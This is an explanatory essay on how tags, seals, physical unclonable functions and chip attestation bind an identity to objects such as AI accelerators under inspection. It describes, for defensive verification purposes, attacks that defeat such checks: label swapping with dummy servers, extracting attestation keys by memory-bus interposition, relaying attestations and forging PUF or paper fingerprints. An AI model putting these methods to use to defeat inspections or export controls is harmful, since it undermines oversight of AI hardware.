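# Physical unclonable functions, tags and tamper-evident seals: binding an identity to a physical object

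## Labels, keys and physical features: three ways to identify an object

Tags, tamper-evident seals and physical unclonable functions tie an identity to a physical object. Someone who returns to an object can use them to check that it is the same one or, in the case of seals, that nobody has opened it in the meantime. Johnston and Garcia, in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, estimate that people have used tags and seals for at least 7,000 years. Shippers put seals on cargo, drug makers on bottles, and nuclear inspectors on equipment and containers. In the 1980s arms control researchers proposed using tags to count missiles.

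Interest has since spread to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China, and researchers who study possible international agreements on AI want inspectors to be able to recognize individual chips. All of these cases involve a verifier, who wants assurance about an object, and a holder, who has the object and may want to cheat.

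Suppose an inspector examines a server with eight accelerators in a data center and records what is there. (Eight is realistic, since NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the company's HGX B200 and B300 products protect work that runs across up to eight chips.) When the inspector returns a year later, the holder points to a server with eight accelerators. The inspector needs to know whether it is the same server, with the same chips inside.

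The inspector can identify the object by a label written on it, a key stored in it, or a physical feature of the object itself. A cheat has to do different work to fake each one.

### Something written: the label

NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* identifies serial numbers and bar codes as the simplest tags. A cheat can fake the identification by printing a new label or by moving a genuine one to another object.

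A recent US prosecution suggests that a hair dryer can be enough to swap labels. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a press release about an indictment, describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, many of which went on to China without a license. The defendants allegedly showed auditors thousands of dummies, which were non-working physical replicas in a rented warehouse. Before a later inspection by the Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras recorded one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker preparing the dummies by using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers.

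Most of these claims are still allegations. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges. The company is not a defendant. However the case ends, an inspector who only compares stickers with a list can find every number correct in a room full of dummy servers.

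Relabeling can also hide what a genuine chip is. The US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a complaint alleging that workers at US warehouses replaced the NVIDIA labels on GPUs (graphics processing units) with the name of a company that did not exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust" and suggests securing each chip's identity with a secret key or a physical feature.

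### Something stored: the key

A device that proves it contains a secret number by announcing it reveals the number to everyone listening. Public-key cryptography avoids this with a key pair, two mathematically related numbers that a computer generates together. The private key stays secret, but the public key can be given to anyone because deriving the private key from it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

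A digital signature is a number that a device computes from its private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail.

The inspector sends the device a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before. The number must be new because the holder could record a signature on a fixed message and replay it indefinitely. The device signs the number and returns the signature as its response. If the signature is valid, whatever produced it had use of the private key after the inspector chose the number.

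Anyone can generate a key pair, so a verifier also needs to know whose key it is. The manufacturer provides this information in a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a device it made. Certificates usually come in chains. For a switch tray, a unit that connects GPUs, NVIDIA documents a chain that runs from a root authority to an intermediate authority and then to an authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the individual devices. A verifier who trusts the root can check each certificate down to the tray's.

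NVIDIA's current accelerators work this way. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU at the factory and states that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to it. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a reference page from the software vendor Edgeless Systems, describes the same arrangement for the older H100, in which each chip has its own key pair and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the public key.

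To impersonate such a chip, a cheat must extract the key. That may be difficult, but it only has to be done once, because the key is a number and any copy of it works as well as the original. If other objects share the key, the cheat can impersonate them too. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) examines this problem for electronic tags on weapons. If every tag holds different secrets, each one need only resist tampering that leaves no trace. If all the tags are identical, they must also resist destructive methods, because the holder can destroy a few in the laboratory, learn the secret and manufacture any number of copies.

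A tag can also use stored secrets without signatures. Fetter and Garwin proposed a scheme that works like a set of single-use passwords. The verifier loads each tag with a list of secret numbers and keeps a copy. At every reading, the tag reports its serial number, how many times inspectors have read it, and the next secret on the list, then erases that secret. The holder can listen to the whole exchange without learning anything that would help it forge the next reading.

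### Something it is: the physical feature

The third approach is to measure the object's physical features. Fetter and Garwin suggested taking a three-dimensional image of a patch of a fiberglass missile canister, or blowing glitter into a layer of epoxy on the weapon and recording where the flakes settle. The pattern can be public, because security depends on the difficulty of physically reproducing the same complicated three-dimensional arrangement, at least closely enough to pass the measurement. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a structure whose uncontrolled manufacturing variation produces measurable responses that are meant to be infeasible to reproduce.

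A middle course is to build in artificial features and not tell the holder about all of them. Fetter and Garwin mention altered isotopes in one small part of a tag. A counterfeiter could never be sure that they had copied everything. But the verifier has to take some tags back to a laboratory to check such features, and a holder may reasonably object to carrying a device with undisclosed contents.

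Identifying an object by measurement requires enrollment, a first trusted measurement that the verifier stores for later comparison. In the example, the inspector took this measurement last year. If the holder had already swapped in a different server by then, the stored measurement describes the wrong server, and every later inspection of that server will find a match without revealing the swap.

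Unlike signatures, measurements are also noisy. Dust, wear, temperature and camera angle all change the reading a little, so the verifier has to decide how closely a reading must match. A loose threshold produces more false acceptances, in which a wrong object passes, while a strict one produces more false rejections, in which the right object fails. Johnston and Garcia observe that lowering one error rate usually raises the other, and that in most uses of seals the two errors are about equally unwelcome, because accusing someone of tampering has serious consequences.

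False alarms are harder to avoid when there are more objects to check. If a method wrongly rejects 1% of genuine accelerators, and the errors are independent, an inspector who checks eight of them will see at least one false alarm on about 8% of visits (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077). An inspector who checks all 10,000 accelerators at a larger site should expect about 100 false alarms per visit. Fetter and Garwin worried that a holder might deliberately cause false alarms so that a later violation would look like another malfunction.

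### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Now suppose that the inspector sends eight fresh challenges to the server and gets eight valid signatures back. It would be natural to conclude that the server is in order. But that conclusion combines four separate claims:

- A valid key answered.
- This chip answered.
- This chip is in this container, in this place.
- Nobody has opened the container.

The signatures show that valid keys were used. To conclude that the chips in the room produced them, the inspector has to assume that nobody has extracted the keys and that nobody is relaying the challenges to the genuine chips somewhere else and passing the answers back. A relay works without breaking any cryptography. Fetter and Garwin saw the same problem with tags that inspectors read from a distance. They proposed giving inspectors direct access to the tag or, failing that, including coded information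 about time and location in the tag's response.

All eight signatures would still verify even if the holder had moved the chips to a different server and wired that server to the inspector's terminal. They would also verify if the chips were still in the original server but someone had opened its case in March, attached a device to the connections between the accelerators, and closed it again.

NVIDIA's documentation is consistent with this division. *GPU Claims* lists the results that verifying software produces from a GPU's attestation, a signed statement about what the GPU is and what software it runs. The results cover whether the random number matches the one the verifier sent, whether the certificates are valid and unrevoked, whether the signature is correct, whether the firmware measurements match reference values, and whether debugging features are on, along with the hardware model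 and a device identifier. The entry closest to describing physical surroundings is optional and covers the GPU's interfaces to NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another. No entry concerns the building, the enclosure or whether anyone has opened it. Attestation can itself fail, but even a perfect attestation would not establish the last two claims.

### Tags, seals and why each needs the other

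Tags and seals help verify claims that signatures cannot. A tag is a feature, attached or intrinsic, that identifies one object among similar ones. Tags are useful for enforcing limits because, as Fetter and Garwin argued, they turn a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged items. An inspector then does not have to count everything at once, and a single accelerator without a valid tag is evidence of a violation.

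A seal is meant to show, at a later inspection, whether someone has opened a container. Johnston and Garcia distinguish it from a lock, which is meant to resist or delay entry, and from a burglar alarm, which reports an intrusion immediately.

A tag fails if the holder can transfer it to another object without detection, which Johnston and Garcia call "lifting" the tag. The stickers and the hair dryer were an example of this. A tag therefore needs some of the properties of a seal, because it must show signs of tampering if anyone takes it off. Even with strong glue, it matters which part the tag is attached to. Fetter and Garwin give the example of a tag that nobody can remove from the fender of a tank. The holder can unbolt the fender and fit it to other tanks in turn, so that each passes inspection with the same tag. A tag on the turret would do better, because the turret makes up much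 of the tank's value and is hard to remove or conceal. A tag on the lid of an AI server has the same weakness as one on the fender. The rules restrict the accelerators inside, and anyone with a screwdriver can move the lid to another machine.

Each seal needs its own identity, at least a serial number and preferably something harder to copy. If all seals of one type look alike, the holder of a sealed box can cut the seal off, open the box and put on a new one. The IAEA, the UN-affiliated agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, has designed a seal whose parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces, so that nobody can replicate or replace them without detection.

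The two also work together on the object itself. Fetter and Garwin considered tagging the canister of a mobile missile, since a tag on the missile would be hard to read. With a tag alone, the holder could replace the permitted missile with a forbidden one and bring it into an official repair depot in the tagged canister. A seal on the canister would reveal the swap. But an intact seal is not evidence of what was in the box when the seal was applied. If the inspector identified eight accelerators, watched the lid close and then sealed the box, an unbroken seal a year later is good evidence that the same eight are inside. If the inspector took the holder's word for the contents and sealed a box that was already closed, it may contain eight dummies even though the seal is unbroken.

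### The holder as adversary

Here the suspect is the server's owner, whereas locks and alarms usually protect owners against outsiders. The owner runs the server every day and can keep it unobserved for years between visits. If the owner is a state, it may have a national laboratory to help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists this among the unsolved problems of relying on security features in AI chips, because untrusted parties may control the chips' physical and digital surroundings, which makes more kinds of attack possible. Flawed security features are also expensive to correct, since that could mean replacing millions of chips.

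The holder can also choose when to cheat. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) studies how to count nuclear warheads without giving inspectors direct access to them. It acknowledges that the host could swap real warheads for mock-ups at essentially any time, and that its basic design would not detect the swap.

People who test seals tend to have far fewer samples than real adversaries do. Johnston and Garcia, who assessed tags and seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, report that clients often gave their team only one sample and wanted it back undamaged. A thorough assessment needs dozens or hundreds, some of which the testers must destroy. Adversaries can practice on as many as they like, since most manufacturers give samples away. A report that testers failed to defeat a seal is therefore weak evidence of its security, unless it includes how long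 they tried and what they used.

The holder's legitimate interests also limit what the verifier can ask for. A government will not accept a tag that broadcasts the position of its missiles or gathers information the agreement does not call for. Fetter and Garwin proposed that the verifier supply twice as many tags as needed and let the holder pick half of them at random to take apart. This would reassure the holder that the tags contain no cameras or homing beacons, but it would also give the holder's laboratory a large supply of genuine tags to study.

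Finally, the holder controls access to the site. Fetter and Garwin thought an inspector would be unlikely ever to find an untagged missile, because a cheating government would make excuses to delay or refuse the visit. They expected the verifier to have to act on more ambiguous signs, such as a refused inspection, a damaged tag or a hurried movement of equipment out of a declared site.

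## What an attestation signature proves about a chip

A holder who controls the site also controls the cable between the inspector's terminal and the server. Before the inspector can get from eight valid signatures to eight chips in the room, three things have to be true of each signature:

1. The signature is valid.
2. Only this chip holds the key that made it.
3. The answer came straight from the chip.

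An inspector can check mathematically that a signature was made with a particular private key. The inspector must assume that no other device has that key and that the answer came from the chip being inspected, because a signature doesn't show how many copies of the key exist or whether the answer was relayed from elsewhere.

Many recent attacks on those assumptions target trusted execution environments, or TEEs. A TEE is a protected area of a server's main processor. It encrypts its memory, so even someone who runs the operating system shouldn't be able to read it, and the processor signs attestations about the software inside. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. TEEs also matter for accelerators, because NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which should keep a GPU's work secret from whoever runs the server, works with a TEE in the main processor.

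### Copying the key

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed an attack that copies attestation keys out of Intel servers, described in their paper *TEE.fail*. The attack uses memory-bus interposition, in which a device fitted between the memory modules and the rest of the server observes the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They took keys from machines that Intel's verification rated "UpToDate", so a verifier would have seen no sign of a missing update.

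Intel certifies a key for each machine, and the machine uses it to certify the keys that sign individual reports. With a copy of the machine's key, the team could certify their own signing keys and sign any report, including reports about software that had never run in a TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still got Intel's highest rating. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the machine's owner already has but an outsider would have to break in to get.

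Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out a few weeks earlier. WireTap cost less than $1,000 and took under 45 minutes to extract a signing key for SGX. According to the Ritual essay, WireTap's discoverers demonstrated it against four blockchain networks, and the test version of one network accepted a forged attestation and released a secret meant for genuine members. Battering RAM, which Sakurai (2026) discusses in *TEE Anchor*, makes several memory addresses lead to one physical location and uses the overlap to extract secrets. Intel's notice about the newer attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes both earlier attacks as specific to its third-generation Xeon platforms, which use DDR4, an older type of memory. The TEE.fail attack works on DDR5, which newer servers use.

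Sakurai traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the processors' deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize repeats without decrypting anything. SGX on personal computers used to vary the encryption at every write, but it covered far less memory than a server needs. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

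Storing the key more securely would not have stopped TEE.fail either, because the attack recovered the key while the processor was using it. *Mind the Gap*, by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, suggests that future chips could generate their root keys from physical unclonable functions, but that would not protect a key in use.

Fitting an interposer means opening the server, so a good seal on the case could reveal it, but a seal would not reveal an extraction done entirely in software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports such an attack, which recovers the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their keys for signing attestations.

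The number of keys a cheating owner needs depends on what the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts any genuine processor, one key from one secondhand machine is enough. An inspector who recorded the public keys of eight particular accelerators last year would reject that key, so the owner would have to extract the private keys from those eight. That is more work, but the owner has the chips and a year to do it. The owner could then copy the eight keys to a laptop, sell the accelerators, and use the laptop to produce their signatures.

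### Forwarding the question

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation without needing a GPU's key. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Normally the verifier relies on protected software in the main processor to report correctly which GPU it is using. Because the team could forge the processor's attestation, they could run unprotected software instead and use it to submit the borrowed GPU attestation. Two applications then passed the check while running without any TEE protection.

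Borrowing a genuine device's answer in this way is called a relay or proxy attack. In the inspector's case, the holder could move the eight accelerators to another city and leave a server full of dummies in the rack to forward each challenge to them over the network. A fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because the real chips sign it after the inspector sends it.

An attacker can also combine evidence from two machines. Sakurai considers a verifier who asks for an attestation and for proof that the machine belongs to a reputable organization. The attacker gets a genuine attestation from a machine at home, copies the organization's published certificates, and sends the two together. If the verifier cannot tell that they concern different machines, the check passes.

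### Timing the reply

A relay takes time, because no signal travels faster than light. Between sending a challenge and receiving the reply, the verifier waits for a signal to cover the distance to the chip twice. This gives an upper limit:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time / 2

Distance bounding uses the time a chip takes to reply to limit how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. A reply within one microsecond puts the chip no more than 150 meters away, and a reply within one millisecond puts it no more than 150 km away. Signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, but the verifier should not assume the slower speed, because the holder may have a faster link. A holder can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look nearer as long as the key stays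 in the chip.

But the measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Sakurai cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in many servers. With that delay, the formula gives a limit of 82,500 km, about four times the distance to the far side of the Earth.

The verifier can subtract the time that a genuine chip normally takes to reply, but that time varies, and each millisecond of variation can hide up to 150 km of extra distance to the chip. Forwarding a challenge through 1,000 km of fiber and back adds about 10 milliseconds, which a careful verifier might notice. Forwarding it to a building 500 meters away adds about 5 microseconds, which would be too little to distinguish from the normal variation. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach therefore claim only that timing makes long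 proxy paths observable. Protocols designed for distance bounding are more precise because they time a much simpler exchange, often a single bit each way, which they repeat many times and tie to the key by other steps. But a chip has to support such a protocol, and a TEE's ordinary attestation is a full signed report.

Timing is also no help once somebody has copied the key. A laptop under the inspector's table could answer faster than the real chips.

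### When physical attacks are out of scope

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by pointing to their threat models, which set out the attacks a product is designed to resist. Intel wrote that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, treats these attacks as evidence that AMD was right to exclude physical attacks. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these enclaves are supposed to protect against.

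I think the disagreement is mostly about who the customer is.

Leaving physical attacks out of scope is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider. Such a customer mainly fears other tenants, stolen passwords and malicious software, and already trusts the provider to secure the building. *Mind the Gap*, by the Ethereum research company Flashbots, points out that the customer also has a contract and can go to court if something goes wrong. The Ritual essay describes armed guards and biometric checks at Google's data centers, and argues that fitting an interposer there would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it.

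Trusting whoever has physical access to the chip stops being reasonable when that person is the one the attestation should keep honest. Chuang and colleagues observe that many applications use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator, although the vendors rely on the operator for physical security. According to the Ritual essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or began to do so afterwards.

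*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for certifying properties of secret software without disclosing it, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that a neutral third party host the machine so that nobody with an incentive to cheat has physical access to it, whereas in an inspection the holder has both the incentive and the access.

### Vouching for the building

Because the vendors do not promise to resist physical attacks, several groups have tried to prove where a machine is, or at least whose it is.

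*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds a second signer that belongs to the data center, the server's TPM. The TPM records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts, and can sign the record. Intel vouches for the processor, and the cloud provider vouches for the TPM. The verifier asks for a report from both the processor and the TPM and checks that the reports describe the same machine. Both reports must contain the fresh random number, their records of the startup software must agree, and the processor's report must contain a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key.

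The scheme is meant to detect someone who runs the software at home and forwards only the TPM's part of the exchange to a machine in the cloud. Flashbots explains that the processor at home would refer to a different TPM key from the one in the cloud, which reveals the cheating. In the version for customers who rent a whole server, the TPM also locks its signing key to an approved set of startup software, so a modified system cannot use it.

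The security argument assumes that the adversary cannot forge hardware signatures. Someone who extracted a key from a processor at home could presumably put the correct fingerprint in a forged report. To rule that out, the verifier would also need to know which processors belong to the provider.

An Intel TDX attestation comes with a certificate that contains an identifier unique to the platform. Google now publishes a registry, described in a Flashbots forum post, where anyone can look up the identifier and learn whether the host is Google's. A key stolen from a machine elsewhere fails this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. Before the registry existed, according to the Ritual essay, anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked as if it came from a Google data center.

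Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) extends the idea to any owner of suitable Intel machines. The owner, or someone acting for them, signs a statement that the platform with a given identifier belongs to a named organization. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. POE is simpler than DCEA, but it does not cover the software that runs beneath the protected area. Intel has released tools for making and checking endorsements.

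Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Their format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. They advise signers to keep the validity period short, though Intel's tool defaults to five years.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the DCEA paper that shares its name, keeps a joint registry linking processors to physical locations. Sakurai reports that registering a machine requires demanding checks, such as having members witness it in person, and that additions need a majority vote. zkVerify (2025), which took part in the first ceremony, reports that members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. According to the Ritual essay, only the human witnessing is in operation, and continuous monitoring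 is still planned. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists Secret Network and Phala Network as members, and their systems were among the targets of the 2025 attacks. They have good reason to want sound checks, but also a commercial interest in their machines passing.

With each of these repairs, the verifier relies on someone's word that a machine is in a well-guarded building. For DCEA, POE and Google's registry, that is usually the company that runs the building. Rezabek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a cloud provider caught attacking its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That may hold for a commercial cloud with many customers, but the argument is much weaker for a data center that belongs to a government under inspection, or for a provider that its government can compel to cooperate.

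The information also goes out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that if a corrupt operator carried an endorsed machine out of the building, it would keep passing attestation until the endorsement expired or someone updated the inventory. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless, but a thief has no reason to do one.

An endorsement from the holder would give an inspector little assurance, because the holder is the suspect. The inspector would have to visit the site, identify the machines and sign the endorsements. Intel's format allows this, since the signer need not be the owner. But the identifiers belong to the main processors, so the inspector would still have to link the accelerators to those processors. If the holder had copied a processor's key before the visit, the endorsement would also cover the copy. The endorsement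 would remain valid if the holder later moved the server off the site or opened it to fit an interposer, and the inspector would learn of this only if something on the case or the rack had recorded it.

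## What 'unclonable' means, tested on optical tokens, paper and printed marks

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, identifies an object by random details of its structure, such as the positions of glass spheres in a piece of plastic, instead of by a key that a thief could copy. A thief who recorded the positions would still have to make a second piece of plastic that matched them.

But "unclonable" can mean at least three things: that nobody can build a physical copy of the object, that nobody can calculate its responses, or that nobody can send a false signal to the device that reads it. An object can be unclonable in one sense and not in another.

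### A token full of glass spheres

Ravi Pappu first stated the idea in full in his doctoral research at MIT. *Physical One-Way Functions* (Pappu, 2000) takes its name from cryptography, where a one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do and infeasible to reverse. Researchers now call physical one-way functions PUFs.

Pappu's team made tokens of clear epoxy, 10 by 10 by 2.5 mm, with glass spheres inside. The materials cost about one cent per token. When a laser beam enters the token, the light scatters from sphere to sphere and leaves by many paths of slightly different lengths. The waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others, so a camera on the far side records a pattern of bright and dark spots, called speckle. Moving the spheres by less than a micrometer can change the pattern beyond recognition.

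The angle and position of the laser are the challenge, and the speckle pattern is the response. To make patterns easy to compare, software measures how brightness varies in different parts of the image, at several scales and in several directions, and converts the measurements into a 2,400-bit string.

The team read four tokens at 144 angles each, producing 576 strings of 2,400 bits. On average, two strings disagreed in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. If all 2,400 bits had been independent, the share that disagreed would have had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The measured standard deviation was about 3.3 points, which is what 233 independent bits would produce (0.25 / 0.00107 ≈ 233, where 0.00107 is the measured variance). Combining readings from two angles raised the number of independent bits to 461.

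When the team drilled a hole about 0.5 mm wide and 1 mm deep into a token, 46% of its bits changed, so its reading looked almost like a different token's.

### Deciding whether two readings match

After ordinary handling, repeat readings of the tokens at the same angle differed from the originals in 25% of their bits on average. The verifier counts the bits that differ between the enrolled string and the new one (the Hamming distance) and accepts the object if the count does not exceed a threshold.

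Suppose that a reading gives 128 independent bits. Each bit has a 10% chance of disagreeing if the object is the same and a 50% chance if it is a different one, so the inspector expects about 13 disagreements for the right object and 64 for a wrong one. The inspector accepts anything up to 32. The two error rates follow from the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of a certain number of heads in 128 coin tosses:

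false acceptance = Σ (k = 0 to 32) C(128, k) × 0.5¹²⁸ ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁹

false rejection = Σ (k = 33 to 128) C(128, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

Here C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits disagree. A wrong object passes about once in 156 million tries, and the right one fails about once in 3.6 million. An inspector who checks 10,000 accelerators per visit would see a false alarm on roughly one visit in 360.

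These rates depend heavily on the bits being independent. If the 128 bits were really 64 identical pairs, the same threshold would accept a wrong object about once in 26,000 tries and reject the right one about once in 7,400. This matters for Pappu's 2,400 bits, which were equivalent to only 233 independent ones.

The calculation also assumes that the wrong object is random. A counterfeiter would try to make a copy just good enough to meet the threshold, which already allows for errors caused by dust and wear. An imitation that gets each bit right 80% of the time would disagree in only about 26 places and pass about 93% of the time.

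For the real tokens, Pappu's team fitted a bell curve to each set of distances and put the threshold where the curves crossed, at 41% disagreement. At that threshold, a genuine token fails about 1% of the time, and the fitted curves imply that a wrong one passes about 0.3% of the time. Those rates are for a single reading, and taking readings from more angles reduces both.

### Three claims in one word

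In the strongest sense of "unclonable", not even the manufacturer can make a copy. *Fast and Robust Speckle Pattern Authentication by Scale Invariant Feature Transform algorithm* (2025) makes this claim about optical PUFs. If it is true, the verifier does not have to trust the manufacturer to keep every token unique.

Pappu's team based this claim on the limits of manufacturing. A copier could locate every sphere, for example with a three-dimensional scan, but would then have to build a structure with details smaller than a micrometer throughout its volume. The best processes for making tiny three-dimensional structures at the time could stack about five layers, and a copy would have needed tens of thousands. No law of physics forbids such a copy, so the argument needs rechecking as manufacturing improves.

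The argument also applies only to a copier who starts from a finished token. A maker who wants two similar tokens could try to produce them together. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (2026) models twin tokens made by the same process, which deviate slightly from a common structure, so that two people can derive a shared secret from them. The model does not show that anyone can make good twins, but a verifier who relies on the maker's inability to do so should know how the maker produced the tokens.

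The claim that nobody can calculate the responses is about information, and a cheat can attack it in two ways. One is to measure every response in advance and store the results. Pappu's team estimated that a full table would take at least 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. Storing that much was a serious obstacle in 2002, but a single hard drive can now hold it. The team's sensitivity tests implied about 24 billion distinguishable readings per token, so a machine that took 1,000 readings a second would need about nine months to measure them all. A holder who has the token to themselves between annual inspections would have enough time.

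The other way is to simulate the light. The team estimated that this would take about 10²⁶ operations and called it infeasible. Ten thousand of today's AI accelerators, each running roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about four months to calculate one response, which is far too slow to be useful. There may be a shortcut, because light waves add linearly, so a token's response to a combination of beams can be worked out from its response to each beam separately. Pappu's team acknowledged this and suggested using materials in which light does not add linearly.

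The third claim, that nobody can feed the reader a false signal, drew an objection the day the team published. Minar (2002), in a mailing-list post titled *unforgeable optical tokens?*, quotes the objection that an attacker can "simply forge what the sensor is expecting even if you can't forge the token." Pappu's team had an answer for one version of this attack, a hologram that imitates the token. The hologram would have to contain about 10¹¹ patterns at once, and each would be too faint to see. But an attacker who controls the reading terminal does not need a hologram, because the terminal can send the verifier the right bits.

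*A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions* defines unclonability and unpredictability separately, and adds robustness, which means that repeated readings give stable results. Unclonability and unpredictability need separate definitions because an object can have one without the other. A sheet of paper may be impossible to rebuild fiber by fiber, yet anyone who has scanned it once can predict what another scan will look like. If two tokens are similar enough to give the same responses, the second can stand in for the first even when nobody could calculate those responses. A terminal can also return a correct answer without anyone copying the token or predicting its response, by relaying the inspector's challenge to the only token in another city.

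PUFs also differ in how many challenges they accept. Rührmair and Holcomb (2014), in *PUFs at a Glance*, describe the two main types:

- A weak PUF has very few challenges, often only one. Its response has to stay secret, usually inside a chip that uses it as a key.
- A strong PUF has so many challenges that nobody can record all the responses, even with the object in hand for a long time. Anyone may put challenges to it, and knowing many of the answers should not help in predicting the others.

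"Weak" and "strong" refer to these properties, not to grades of security. A weak PUF can protect a key well if its response stays secret, and a strong PUF is useless once somebody has a good model of it. Both types exist in silicon. Pappu's token was the first strong PUF proposed.

Rührmair and Holcomb point out that a clone only has to give the same responses as the original, not resemble it in every detail. If the object has a single challenge, the clone has to match only one response.

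### Fingerprints of blank paper

Pappu's tokens are attached to a product, but paper already has a random structure of its own, so a passport or a medicine box might serve as its own tag. Buchanan and colleagues (2005), in *Forgery*, reported that almost all paper documents, plastic cards and product packaging carry a fingerprint of microscopic surface imperfections, which they described as virtually impossible to modify in a controlled way. Their portable scanner moved a focused laser across the surface and, according to Scientific American, measured the scattered light at four angles. Dumé (2005), in *Surfaces have built-in “fingerprints”*, reported that the method might make holograms, chips and special inks unnecessary on identity cards and drug packaging.

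Clarkson, Weyrich and colleagues (2009), in *Fingerprinting Blank Paper Using Commodity Scanners*, used an office scanner instead of a laser. The scanner lights the page from one side, so a slope in the surface looks brighter or darker depending on which way it faces. The team scanned each page four times, turning it 90 degrees between scans. Subtracting opposite scans cancels most of what is printed on the page and leaves the slope of the surface at each point.

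Their software then picks 100 small patches spread over the page and compares each with 32 random templates. Each comparison gives one bit, which records whether the slopes mostly agree with the template or mostly oppose it. The result is a string of 3,200 bits.

In the main test, the team scanned five sheets of copy paper five times each and compared the results using 40 random selections of patches and templates. Strings from the same sheet differed in 99 bits on average and never in more than 177. Strings from different sheets differed in about 1,600 bits and never in fewer than 1,490. Any threshold between 177 and 1,490 would have sorted all 12,000 comparisons correctly.

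The fingerprint also survived rough treatment:

| Treatment of the sheet | Average bits changed, out of 3,200 |
|---|---|
| None | 99 (3%) |
| Scribbling with a pen | 286 (9%) |
| Printing text over it | 562 (18%) |
| Five minutes in water, then drying and ironing | 570 (18%) |

Clarkson and colleagues put the chance of an error for an undamaged sheet at 1 in 10¹⁴⁸, but they got that number by fitting bell curves to the measured distances and extending them far beyond the data, so it should not be taken literally. The test found no errors in 10,000 comparisons between different sheets. Even if all the comparisons had been independent, that would only show that the error rate is probably below about 0.03%, and they were not independent because they all involved the same five sheets. The wide gap between same-sheet and different-sheet distances is good evidence that the method can tell ordinary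 sheets apart, but it is little guide to how often something unusual, such as a badly worn page or a faulty scanner, would cause a mistake.

None of these tests involved a forger. Clarkson and colleagues considered forgery separately, and its difficulty depends on what the forger knows. If the verifier keeps the choice of patches secret until the check, the forger has to reproduce the whole surface. If the forger has the original and knows which patches the verifier will examine, the forger only has to alter those patches on another sheet, most cheaply by printing on them. The team tested a high-end office printer, which placed dots about as accurately as a scanner can measure. But the dots were about ten times wider than the printer's advertised resolution suggested, and they disturbed the surrounding surface unpredictably. The team left open whether a forger could control the surface well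 enough to pass the check.

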